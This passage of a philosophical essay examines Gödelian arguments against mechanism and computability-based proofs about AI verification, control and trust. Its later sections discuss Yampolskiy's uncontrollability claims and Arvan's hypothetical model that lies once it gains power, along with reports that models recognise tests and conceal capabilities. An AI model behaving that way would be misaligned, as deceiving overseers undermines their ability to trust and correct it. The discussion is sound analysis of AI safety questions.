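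Lucas's strategy also provably undermines itself. Suppose he has a definite method that, for any consistent machine, names a sentence the machine does not prove. By the Church–Turing thesis, an algorithm can carry out the method, so one machine, K, can print every sentence the method would ever name. If these sentences are consistent with one another, K is a consistent machine, and the method must name a sentence that K does not print. But K prints every sentence the method names, so the sentences must contradict one another.

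Krajewski, who developed this proof from earlier logicians' work, shows in the same way that anyone who undertakes to answer only sound machines, as Penrose does, gives at least one false answer. One could escape both results by using a method that no algorithm can carry out, but claiming to have such a method again assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas replies that our contradictions are occasional malfunctions, whereas an inconsistent system would assert anything. The reply works against a mind that accepts every contradiction, but a mind could also have an inconsistency that has never come up. Even Gottlob Frege, an unusually careful logician, spent years on a system that turned out to be inconsistent.

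### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, objected to settling the matter by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", though he did not defend mechanism. He showed that the same reasoning applies to people. One example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, because he is asserting that he cannot consistently do so. If he is consistent, he therefore cannot assert it, and so it is true. The rest of us can consistently assert it. By the reasoning of step 5, we would have to conclude that our minds are of a different kind from his.

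J. E. Martin and K. H. Engleman later defended Lucas, arguing that he can understand why he cannot assert the sentence and so recognise that it is true. But a machine can be in much the same position. It can prove that if its system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, although it cannot prove the sentence itself.

Penrose faced similar sentences in the 1990s, including "Penrose must err to believe this sentence", from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. In a reply to nine commentators, Penrose (1996) called it a travesty to express his argument this way, because such sentences closely resemble "This sentence is false", which is simply paradoxical. His complaint about the wording is fair, because G(F) is a claim about whole numbers with a definite truth value, while Whiteley's sentence depends on what it means for a person to assert something. But Whiteley's objection doesn't require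 the two to be equally precise. It shows that being unable to assert a particular truth that others can assert need not be a sign of a lesser kind of mind.

### A machine that does not know which machine it is

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf put Lucas's argument into a precise form and found that it did not refute mechanism. A person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. She would have a Gödel sentence, but she could not construct it without knowing her own program. Even if someone gave her the program, she might not recognise it as her own or be able to tell that it was consistent.

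Krajewski illustrates this with robots that people send to the Moon, where they evolve for many generations. One of their descendants, Luke, happens to have exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. By then his program is far too intricate for either of them to analyse. Both can say that Luke's Gödel sentence is true if Luke is consistent, but neither can establish that he is. Luke could also use Lucas's argument to conclude that he is superior to Lucas.

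Penrose accepts that such an unknown algorithm is logically possible but finds it very hard to believe in. It would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our ancestors faced no selection pressure for an algorithm that could do this. He thinks evolution more likely favoured a general, non-algorithmic capacity for understanding. He also objects to talk of a "personal algorithm". His argument concerns the methods of proof that mathematicians share, and mathematicians believe they know what they are doing when they prove something.

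He also doesn't think that engineers could build a robot mathematician with such an algorithm. Its final program might be unreadable, but the engineers would know the procedures that produced it, including any neural networks and simulated evolution. From those procedures one could in principle define a formal system that contains everything the robots would ever assert with complete confidence. But Putnam's objection applies here too. To use the Gödel sentence of that system, one would have to know that the procedures produce only consistent robots, and the engineers could know the procedures without knowing that.

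The appeal to evolution is a reasonable argument about what is likely, but a mechanist can reject it without making a logical error. Penrose has not always been right about what is likely. In 1996 he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as the one in his book, but language models now do. The models' mathematical successes do not refute his argument, though. Lucas had already conceded that machines might outdo people at most of mathematics, and a formal system can contain any proof that Lean can check.

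### Penrose's second argument

Near the end of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gives a different argument, meant to work even if we cannot tell by inspection that a system is sound. The version below follows his restatement. In it, "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that is in principle accessible to humans".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. The methods by which humans prove things are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
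3. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added to it. On the same supposition the added statement is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. I have just seen that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F′ has all my methods of proof and also has the statement "I am F", so F′ should be able to reach G(F′) as well.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system in place of F.

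Penrose's argument improves on Lucas's in step 2. Lucas had to examine an unfamiliar machine and judge that it was consistent. Penrose supposes that the machine captures his own reasoning, so his trust in that reasoning extends to the machine.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought Penrose's second argument much better than his first, which had shown only that people are not using an algorithm they can know to be sound. He accepted that conclusion, because a sound system cannot establish its own soundness. He wrote that the second argument had no obvious flaw, but on reflection he traced the problem to the assumption that we know for certain that we are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without assuming that we are machines.

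Consider a reasoner who can do ordinary arithmetic. She knows that if she can establish something, she can also establish that she believes it, and that she draws the obvious conclusions from her beliefs. She is also certain that she never believes a contradiction. A construction like Gödel's provides a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S".

1. If I believed S, I would believe that I believe it.
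2. I would also believe that I do not believe it, since that is what S states.
3. I would then believe a contradiction, and I am certain that I never do. So I do not believe S.
4. That is what S states, so S is true.

She has now established S, so she believes it and can establish that she believes it. But she has also established that she does not believe it, so her certainty about her own consistency has made her inconsistent. The reasoning doesn't require her to be a machine, so it applies equally to a mind whose thought no algorithm could reproduce. Chalmers concludes that Penrose rejected the wrong assumption: "Perhaps we are sound, but we cannot know unassailably that we are sound."

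Penrose replies that a reasoner can trust herself completely if she restricts what she asserts. He imagines a reasoner who asserts every true P-sentence and whose only other mathematical assertions are that some P-sentences are false. She may privately think that she is always right. The sentence S is about her beliefs and is not a P-sentence, so she never has to say whether it is true, and the contradiction does not arise. Penrose says that his argument concerns only P-sentences and is therefore safe.

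The example shows that self-trust is not always contradictory, but it doesn't clearly rescue the argument, because of the step from F to F′. F′ can use the extra statement "I am F" only if F also supplies conditionals such as "if I am F, then this computation never halts". Such a conditional is partly about the reasoner, so it is not a P-sentence, and Penrose's restriction does not cover it. Yet I have to trust these conditionals to conclude in step 3 that F′ is sound. The contradiction in step 6 may therefore mean either that I am not F or that my trust in my own reasoning does not extend to these conditionals.

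Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford also reject Penrose's case in *Why Gödel's theorem cannot refute computationalism* (1998). They argue that nobody can know that a system's unprovable Gödel sentence is true without already knowing that the system is consistent, and that people cannot prove their own consistency. They think human reasoning is probably inconsistent, and cite what they take to be contradictions in Penrose's own writings.

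Penrose replies to objections about error that he means what mathematicians can see in principle. He argues that their mistakes can be corrected, and that if mathematical reasoning were unsound at its core, science would collapse too. But one can accept, as Chalmers does, that our reasoning is sound and still deny that we are as certain of this as the argument requires.

### Gödel's own conclusion

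In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel concluded more cautiously from his theorems that either the human mind surpasses every machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. Both may be true. The problems he had in mind are of a simple kind, about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

A version of this argument follows from the halting problem. Suppose that an algorithm lists all the P-sentences that humans could ever establish, and that they are all true. If the list contained every true P-sentence, we could decide whether any machine T halts on any input I by running T on I and checking the list until either T halted or "T never halts on I" appeared. No algorithm can do this for every T and I, so the list must omit at least one true P-sentence, which humans can never establish. So if humans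 could establish every true P-sentence and no false ones, no algorithm could list the P-sentences they can establish.

This derivation assumes that what humans could establish is true. According to Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, Gödel's argument has a similar weak point because it assumes that any formal system equivalent to the mind is consistent.

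Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorems alone proved it. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that there might be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition. People might even discover it, but they could not prove that it was equivalent, or that it produced only correct theorems.

Most mathematical logicians agree with Gödel that the theorems do not rule out mechanism, and Krajewski describes the rejection of Lucas's argument as the dominant view among them. They disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some critics hold that we may be consistent machines that do not know it, and others that we may be inconsistent ones. Any machine is either consistent or inconsistent, so the two diagnoses together cover every case, even though a defender can point out that they contradict each other. None of this shows that the mind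 is a machine, and Krajewski, who rejects the argument, says that most people still believe it is not.

### The two debates compared

The Lucas–Penrose argument and the computability proofs against AI safety both start from theorems that nobody disputes. Lucas adds the claim that people can see the truth of a sentence the machine cannot prove. He needs this claim because Gödel's theorem is about formal systems and does not by itself support a conclusion about minds. The claim is false if people share the machine's limit, and unsupported if, as Turing objected, nobody can show that people escape it. In either case Lucas's argument fails, but Gödel's theorem is unaffected.

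Unlike the Lucas–Penrose argument, the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues concerns only algorithms, so it holds whatever people can or cannot do. The proof about clerks who follow rulebooks is a second theorem of the same kind. It does not contradict the first, which does not depend on the second being false.

The parity reply can therefore affect only what people infer from the theorems, such as the bridge premise or a comparison between people and machines. Suppose a hospital keeps a human surgeon instead of using a surgical robot because no algorithm can verify every possible robot. The hospital is assuming, as Lucas did, that the human is exempt from the limit. Its reasoning fails because no algorithm can verify every possible surgeon either, though it may have other reasons to prefer the surgeon. A recent theorem by Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan comes closer to Lucas's argument because,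 unusually, it contrasts AI systems with people.

People also play different roles in the two debates. Lucas and Penrose compare a person with a machine as provers of theorems. In the argument about the clerk, the person is being inspected, and the limit applies to whoever inspects her. Lucas and Penrose's claims about human insight would matter more if the person were the inspector.

### Could a human be the verifier?

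The AI safety proofs cover human inspectors only if human reasoning is computable. In that case, an algorithm could work out anything an inspector can work out from a program's text. If Penrose is right that human reasoning is not computable, the proofs do not by themselves rule out a human verifier.

Given a machine T and an input I, HaltHarm never harms anyone if and only if T never halts on I. The claim that HaltHarm is safe on a given input is therefore a P-sentence, the kind of statement to which Penrose restricts his argument. In his reply to Chalmers, Penrose imagines a reasoner who always knows whether a P-sentence is true. Such a reasoner would be a perfect verifier for HaltHarm.

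Penrose concludes that for any knowably sound algorithm, humans can in principle establish some P-sentence that it misses. It doesn't follow that they can establish every true P-sentence, and Penrose doesn't claim that they can. A human inspector might outdo each such algorithm on some program and still be unable to reach a verdict on others. That inspector would not be a verifier, because a verifier has to answer correctly in every case.

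That would require the stronger view that the mind surpasses every machine and that no true P-sentence is forever beyond human proof. Gödel seems to have leaned towards this view, under which an ideal mathematician with unlimited time could eventually determine, for every program and input, whether HaltHarm is safe. She would still face the limit on inspecting others with the same power.

Actual inspectors are much further from the ideal. Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians often make mistakes and that even the mathematical community may fall well short of what is possible in principle. An engineer reviewing a large program before a deadline cannot wait for an insight that no algorithm could reproduce. Even if she had one, her employer would still need a way to tell it from a mistake.

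## A recent theorem on trusted AI systems, tested on a person

Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California have proved a theorem from which they conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and at human level in reasoning all at once. If a system is accurate and people trust it, those people can solve some problem that the system can't.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) first stated the theorem, using the terms "safe" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new terms fit better, because "safe" meant only that a system makes no false claims. A system that correctly explained to anyone who asked how to make nerve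 gas would have counted as safe. The second version received an honorable mention for best paper at a Harvard conference in June 2026 (*7th Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing*, 2026).

### The three definitions

The theorem is about systems that take a problem and either answer it or abstain, for instance by outputting "don't know".

A system is accurate if, for every problem, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it uses randomness, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct. A system that always abstains is therefore accurate but useless.

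A group of people trusts a system if every member assumes that it is accurate, meaning that it never makes a false claim about any problem. This assumption can rest on a proof, tests or both, and it may be wrong. A system can also be accurate without anyone trusting it.

A system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has a non-zero probability of solving it. A success rate of one in a million on each such problem is enough, but a system doesn't qualify if there is even one it can never solve.

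### Gödel_program

Panigrahy and Sharan begin with checking whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. The system, A, reads a program's text and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A is deterministic and always finishes.

Gödel_program takes no input. It contains a copy of A and runs it on Gödel_program's own text, which a program can reproduce by a standard trick. Gödel_program then loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved" and stops if A outputs anything else.

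1. Suppose A outputs "well-behaved". Gödel_program then loops forever, so the output is false. An accurate A never gives it.
2. An accurate A therefore outputs something else, and Gödel_program stops. So Gödel_program is well-behaved.
3. The output "not well-behaved" would also be false, so an accurate A has to output "don't know".
4. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow steps 1 and 2 and conclude that Gödel_program is well-behaved. These people have solved a problem on which A abstains, so A does not reason at human level.

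Gödel_program uses the same trick as Turing's program D. But A may abstain, so the trick shows only that A must abstain on Gödel_program, not that A cannot exist.

A could prove as well as anyone that *if* A is accurate, Gödel_program halts. Putnam pointed out this conditional to Lucas. The people get further only because they also assume that A is accurate. If A assumed this too and output "well-behaved", Gödel_program would loop and A would be wrong. People can give the answer without this risk because Gödel_program doesn't depend on what they say.

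In this simplest case they don't need to trust A, since they can run Gödel_program and watch it stop. Trust matters in the general version, where A may use randomness and may sometimes run forever. There Gödel_program takes two inputs, a program P and a trace, which is a step-by-step record of a run of A on P. If every step of the trace is one that A could take and the trace ends with "well-behaved", Gödel_program runs P on the same pair of inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, every P with such a trace halts, so Gödel_program halts on all its inputs. Nobody can confirm this by trying them all, because there are infinitely many.

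An accurate A can't certify this program either. If some valid trace certified it, we could give Gödel_program its own text and that trace. Its output would then have to equal its own negation, which is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan state this step for any A, but it requires A to be accurate. An inaccurate A might wrongly certify the program even though it calls itself forever and never produces an output. The theorem is about accurate systems, so it still holds.

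### Time limits, harm and probabilities

As with the clerk's career, we can find out whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps, T, by running it for T steps. But Panigrahy and Sharan show that for some programs, an accurate A can hardly do better than that.

The proof uses a program that runs A to predict whether the program will take more than T steps. If A outputs that it will, the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. The program can stop only after A has output that it will take more than T steps, so if A is accurate, the program does take more than T steps. People who assume that A is accurate can prove this in a few lines, whether T is a thousand or 10^90. But if A gave this answer too early, the program would stop a few steps later, within the limit, and the answer would be false. If those extra steps number c, A must output "don't know" whenever it runs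 for at most T − c steps. With a limit of a million steps and c equal to ten, A can't safely give the answer until after step 999,990, when the program no longer has time to stop within the limit.

The comparison somewhat favors the people, because their short proof assumes that A is accurate, and checking this might take far more than T steps. Still, the result shows that the difficulty does not come from infinite running times. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend it to finding a route through a finite network, by treating each stage of a computation as a point and each step as a link. A similar argument without a time limit covers planning, where the task is to find moves that lead to a goal or prove that none exist.

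The 2025 version conjectured that the theorem extends beyond halting, and the 2026 version proves this for every non-trivial property of a program's behavior, the same range that Rice's theorem covers. One such property is harmlessness, which means never entering a state that somebody has listed as harmful. The proof uses a program that runs A to check whether the program itself is harmless. If A outputs that it is, the program runs a harmful routine, and otherwise it runs a harmless one. An accurate A cannot certify this program as harmless, because the program would then run the harmful routine. The program is therefore harmless, and people who trust A can work that out. The proof requires that A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself.

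The program resembles the adversarial model of Melo and colleagues, which also does the opposite of the verdict on it. But A fails here by being too cautious. A never passes a harmful program, and a company that ran only what A had certified would lose a harmless program but face no danger from it.

Panigrahy and Sharan also weaken the requirement that A never be wrong. They call A calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" for a program with probability p greater than zero, that program's actual probability of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". Trusting A now means assuming that it is calibrated. Their program repeatedly runs A on the program's own text to estimate how often A outputs "halts". It loops forever if the estimate is above one half and halts if the estimate is below. The estimate falls on the correct side of one half at least 99% of the time, unless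 the true rate is exactly one half.

- If A outputs "halts" more than half the time, the program halts with probability at most 0.01. Calibration would require more than 0.25.
- If A outputs "halts" less than half the time but sometimes, the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Calibration would allow less than 0.75.
- If the rate is exactly one half, the program has trouble telling which way to go and halts with probability at most 0.1, when calibration would require at least 0.25.

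So a calibrated A that always finishes never outputs "halts", and the program then halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan state that A abstains with probability 1. They prove slightly less, because A could output "does not halt" in up to a quarter of its runs and still be calibrated, though it never gives the right answer in either case.

### A person in A's place

Every one of these programs contains A or a check on its steps, so A has to be a program. Without source text for a human expert, a programmer who wanted to put her in A's place could at most have the program phone her. Whether the program halted would then depend on her, and she is not part of it. The calibration argument also requires running A many times from the same starting point, but a person remembers having been asked before. As a theorem about programs, the result therefore does not apply to her.

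The reasoning carries over to a person. Suppose Ruth is an expert whose colleagues assume that she never says anything false. At noon one of them, Ben, will ask her, "Will this lamp be on at one o'clock?" She may say yes, no or "no comment". Ben has promised to leave the lamp off if she says yes and to switch it on if she says anything else, and everyone knows that he keeps his promises.

Ruth's answer will be false whether she says yes or no, because the lamp stays off if she says yes and goes on if she says no. Someone who never says anything false must therefore say "no comment", and the lamp will go on. Her colleagues can work this out at eleven and tell each other, but Ruth can't give Ben the correct answer at noon, because giving it would make it false.

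The time-limited version of the theorem also has a human counterpart. Suppose Ben will switch the lamp on as soon as Ruth says that it will stay off until one, and otherwise won't touch it. Her colleagues can tell at noon that the lamp will stay off. Ruth can truthfully say so only in the last moments before one, when Ben no longer has time to reach the switch.

In these examples, Ruth knows how Ben will react and what she intends to say, so she knows where the lamp will end up. As with Whiteley's sentence about Lucas, her only difficulty is that she can't assert one particular truth. The difficulty moves to Ben if the colleagues assume instead that he is infallible and Ruth controls the lamp. Ben then has to say "no comment" and Ruth can give the answer.

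Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, however, implies that an accurate and trusted Ruth does not reason at human level, since other humans can provably solve a problem that she can't. They define the term only for AI systems, but it is odd if a human can fall short of it in this way. They defend the definition with an analogy to chess. If an AI system struggled with positions that most players could easily solve, it would arguably lack some part of human cognition. But a chess position is the same problem for everyone. The question about the lamp is easy for everyone except the person whose answer controls the lamp, and her failure to answer it is no evidence of how well she reasons.

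The definition also makes a system's level depend on other people's beliefs. In the general version of the proof, someone who doesn't assume that A is accurate can prove only the conditional. Once she assumes that A is accurate, she counts as having a solution that A lacks, so A is no longer at human level, although nothing about A has changed. Panigrahy and Sharan come close to saying this when they remark that as more people trust an accurate system, more people can solve a problem that it can't.

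### Trust without infallibility

Ruth's colleagues could predict that the lamp would go on only because they assumed that she is never wrong. If they assume instead that she is right 99% of the time, they can no longer prove it, because she might say yes and be mistaken, and then the lamp stays off. Her record doesn't justify 99% confidence that the lamp will go on either, because Ben has rigged the question so that any definite answer is wrong, and few of the questions in her record were like that.

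The result about calibration allows A to be wrong, but it doesn't describe ordinary trust either. We normally call a weather forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. She can meet that standard overall and still make some very bad forecasts. But people who trust A in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense assume that it is close to the truth about every program, including one designed to defeat it.

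Hardly anyone makes such an assumption about a person. A patient who trusts her surgeon doesn't believe that he has never made a mistake or never will. Philosophers usually treat the possibility of being let down as part of trust. According to the *Trust* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we would have no need to trust people if we had a guarantee that they would come through for us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes trust, to a first approximation, as an attitude that involves non-negligible vulnerability. Someone who trusts A in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense may be vulnerable, since her assumption may be false, but she sees no risk.

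Fingerprint examiners come closest to an exception. *More Than Zero*, an article on errors in fingerprint identification, recounts that they long described their method as infallible and that much of the public believed them. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and an independent examiner agreed. The FBI withdrew the match and apologised a few weeks later, after the Spanish police attributed the print to another man. John Massey, one of the FBI's examiners in the case, still told a reporter, "I'll preach fingerprints till I die. They're infallible."

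Even this claim was about the method more than the people who used it. The FBI had several examiners check the Mayfield match, which would have been pointless if the first examiner could not be wrong. The US Department of Justice now forbids its examiners to claim that fingerprint examination is infallible or has a zero error rate. Forensic Resources dates the current rules to August 2020 and notes that earlier guidance already ruled out claims of infallibility. Courts still hear fingerprint examiners, so people continue to rely on them without the claim of infallibility.

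None of this is a mistake in the theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan do not argue that human reasoning is superior in general, and they distinguish their result from the Lucas–Penrose argument. They accept that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They chose strict definitions partly because even a small chance of error may be intolerable where failure would be catastrophic. Retraining A to handle its own Gödel_program wouldn't help, because the retrained system would have a new one. Panigrahy and Sharan also suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems may encounter programs that call them in practice.

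In both versions of the paper, Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser notions of the three properties could be compatible and still useful in practice, and in the abstract of the first they add that real deployments may rely on them. The trust people place in a surgeon is one such notion. A hospital that trusted an AI system in the same way would expect some mistakes and have staff ready to deal with them, so it would not make the assumption the proof needs.

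## Does the reply refute the proofs or concede them?

The dispute about humans turns on four claims.

1. The theorem: no algorithm can determine, for every AI system, whether it will ever cause harm.
2. The bridge premise: if no algorithm can determine this for every member of a class, nobody can justifiably trust any particular member.
3. Parity: if the theorem holds for AI systems, it also holds for people.
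4. Trust: we justifiably trust some people.

These claims cannot all be true. The theorem and parity together imply that no algorithm can determine, for every person, whether she will ever cause harm. By the bridge premise, nobody can then justifiably trust any particular person, which contradicts the claim about trust. Giving up any one of the claims leaves the other three consistent.

Rejecting the theorem means claiming that some program solves the halting problem. A critic of AI could make the weaker claim that the theorem does not cover finite machines, but he would then have to give up his original proof.

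To reject parity, a critic would have to show that people cannot follow a written rulebook, because the reduction with the clerk assumes only that they can. The critic could instead restrict the bridge premise to machines, but would then need a reason why undecidability rules out trust in a machine and not in a person. The critic's argument would then depend on that reason instead of the theorem.

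One could consistently deny that we are ever justified in trusting anyone, but hardly anybody could live that way. The case against AI would also lose its practical point, since people would deserve no more trust than machines.

Very little is lost by giving up the bridge premise, because no theorem depends on it and it is false even if we don't consider people. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone can see by reading it.

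The bridge premise combines two steps, and this example refutes only one of them. It shows that we can verify a particular system even though no algorithm decides the question for all systems. Because we verify that system by reading its program, the example leaves open whether we can justifiably trust a system that nobody has verified. The surgeon is a better example for that step, because her patients have good reason to trust her although nobody has verified her.

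The parity reply can be read as refuting the case against trusting AI, or as conceding the proofs and basing trust on something else. These readings are compatible, since both accept the theorem, parity and trust in people, and both reject the bridge premise. The reply therefore concedes the proofs and refutes an inference that some people draw from them. The conceding reading adds an account of where trust comes from.

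The refutation shows that the lack of a verifier is not enough to rule out trust, but it doesn't show that any AI system deserves trust. For example, a stranger is no harder to verify than a surgeon, but nobody should let the stranger operate.

### Who holds the bridge premise

Alfonseca and colleagues do not hold the bridge premise, although the title of their paper suggests that they do. They compare containment to checking source code, another problem that no algorithm solves in general and that engineers still work on with approximate methods, which is why they speak of a small error rate. They also discuss whether we could rely on a superintelligence in practice, and write that computability theory "cannot answer this question". They do think that the theory limits our ability to use one AI to guarantee "a null catastrophic risk" from another, but no one asks a surgeon to guarantee zero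 risk. The Max Planck Society's headline, however, does need the bridge premise.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, draws much stronger conclusions. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because a workout would do him good. Yampolskiy argues that none of the four guarantees both safety and control.

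His proof about explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" He argues that whatever the machine does, it violates the order, so it is not fully under control. The same argument applies to a soldier given that order. It shows that no agent can carry out every order that can be stated, but being unable to obey this one doesn't make the soldier more dangerous.

Yampolskiy concludes that engineers will never find a safe design for a superintelligence, because "no such design is possible; it doesn't exist". He relies mainly on the claims that less intelligent agents cannot control more intelligent ones indefinitely, and that anything short of perfect safety is insufficient when humanity's survival is at risk. He does not use the bridge premise to reach his conclusion. He notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs, and he accepts that we can fully verify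 a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

His own example of babies complicates the claim about intelligence. Babies are far less intelligent than their parents and don't control them, but they are much better off with parents than without, even though some parents neglect their children. He uses the example to warn that humanity might end up safe but no longer in charge. It also shows that it can be reasonable to depend on a more capable agent without controlling it, at least if that agent cares about the dependent's welfare.

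The claim about stakes amounts to a narrower premise, that nobody can justifiably trust an agent that could destroy humanity unless it is perfectly safe. A counterexample would have to be a person whom we justifiably trust with the power to destroy humanity. The surgeon can harm only one patient at a time, and even the leaders of nuclear states are a doubtful case. The parity reply therefore does little to refute this premise.

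But the premise does not depend on computability theory. If an algorithm could determine which systems are harmful but needed a trillion years for each one, the premise would count just as heavily against trusting any of them. It would also rule out a system that came with a proof of safety, since, as Yampolskiy points out, we can have only probabilistic confidence that a mathematical proof is correct.

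He also compares AI with humans, but to argue for impossibility. He writes that AI is very likely uncontrollable, and that one can show this "via reduction to the human control problem". He seems to mean that a method for controlling every intelligent agent would also control people, and nobody has such a method. This is not a reduction in the strict sense, because nobody has proved that controlling people is impossible. Even if we accept the argument, it shows only that AI systems may be as uncontrollable as people, whom we trust in many roles.

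Yampolskiy would not be satisfied with the human standard. He argues that a superintelligence with our values would be as unsafe as a typical person, and that "we cannot accept human-like behavior from machines". He also expects society to reject machines that make mistakes, even if they make fewer than people do.

He places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the control problem is solvable. This is a fair demand of a company that offers a guarantee. But a company that promises only a low risk should provide evidence of how low it is, which a proof that perfect control is possible in theory would not do. His closing advice is milder than his conclusions. He writes that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts", and that this is a lot better than doing nothing.

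### What people have used the comparison for

CSER made the comparison in 2021 to defend research on AI safety and on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software meets its specification. Many press reports had implied that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. If that were true, CSER wrote, funders would have to withdraw resources from both fields.

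After denying that people are unpredictable in principle, CSER argues that programs can do better. Engineers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary subroutines, and researchers have already proved that an operating system is correctly implemented. CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. It is therefore not asking anyone to trust AI systems just because people are no better. It warns that complex programs may still be hard to predict in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

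In *Why humans can't trust humans*, Downes (2023) makes the reply as a parody. He takes an article from The Conversation about why people can't trust AI and replaces "AI" with "human" almost throughout. The original article is about opaque systems and does not mention computability. Its premise, that we cannot trust something if we don't understand how it works, is related to the bridge premise.

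The substitution is a rough test of which complaints are specific to machines. For example, it is still true that nobody can look into a brain with trillions of adjustable connections and explain why its owner made a particular decision. But it is false that a human's picture of the world is largely static and comes from training data. People keep learning, so that complaint reflects a real difference between humans and machines.

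The parody also adapts the US government's requirement that a person approve a machine's decisions or be able to interrupt them. In Downes's version, one human must approve or be able to interrupt another's decisions, and he adds the words "checks and balances". Many institutions already work this way. Downes never states a conclusion, so the parody could mean either that the original worries about AI were silly or that we should check AI systems as we check one another.

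### Arvan's argument for policing AI

*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article for Scientific American, is the clearest example of the conceding reading. It summarises a proof that Arvan published in the journal *AI & Society*. The proof concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and goes roughly as follows.

1. Researchers can observe a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might face. This is true whether they test its answers or study its inner workings.
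2. Many different rules fit whatever they observe. "Tell humans the truth" fits the same past behavior as "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie".
3. These two rules differ only from that date on, so no earlier observation can reveal which of them the model has learned.
4. One can construct such a rival for every harmless rule, however much evidence there is. Researchers can therefore never reliably establish that a model is aligned with human values.

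Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and Nelson Goodman gave a famous example of it in the 1950s. In a simplified version, every emerald anyone has examined fits the rule "emeralds are green", but also fits the rule "emeralds are green until 2030 and blue afterwards". Any later date would work too.

This obstacle differs from the one in the computability proofs, where the verifier has a complete description of the agent. In Arvan's argument, the observations don't contain the answer, and they wouldn't even if every program halted.

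The difference matters because developers have a complete description of a language model: its parameters and the program that runs them. As with Agarwal's two classifiers, someone who could read the parameters could find a rule with a date in it without waiting for the date. He denies that research into models' inner workings has achieved anything like this. He may be right, but not because past behavior underdetermines the rule a model follows.

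Arvan concludes that we can get adequately aligned behavior from AI only in the way we get it from people, "through police, military and social practices". These practices encourage good behavior, deter bad behavior and correct those who misbehave.

But his argument threatens the practices he recommends. "Policing deters crime" fits the record of past crime no better than "policing deters crime until 1 January 2030". If past behavior can never support a prediction about a model, it can't support the prediction that policing will work next year, or even that bread will go on being nourishing. Because the argument stops us learning anything from experience, it gives us no reason to prefer policing to testing.

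Arvan could answer that policing doesn't require prediction, because the police can arrest a thief after the theft, whereas a safety test is useful only if it indicates how the model will behave later. But policing has this advantage only if the police can still act after the offence. In his own example, the model begins to lie when it gains power over humanity, and by then, he says, it is too late to prevent the harm, so the police would also be too late.

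He could also answer that a hidden date is far-fetched for bread but not for a language model. He points out that models can recognise tests, give the answers they predict testers want, and conceal what they can do. A model with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well until it was powerful. This is better than the underdetermination argument, but it relies on observations of models' behaviour so far. If those observations can justify suspicion, others could in principle justify some confidence.

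Arvan says that infinitely many misaligned goals are consistent with any set of test results, but he says the same of aligned goals. Counting the goals therefore doesn't show which kind is more likely. For that, we would need to know what kinds of goals training tends to produce.

He could lower the standard of evidence and claim only that policing has usually worked and will probably keep working. But safety tests would then also count as evidence, and the dispute would be about how good each kind of evidence is.

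### Whether to hold AI to a higher standard

Philosophers have also debated a narrower question, whether we should demand better explanations from algorithms than from human officials. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that we ask too much of algorithms, possibly because we overestimate how transparent people are. A judge who refuses bail can give reasons, but she may have thought of them after deciding on a hunch she can't explain. Young (2022) reports a similar suggestion from Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and his colleagues, that opaque human decisions bother us less because we wrongly believe we understand them.

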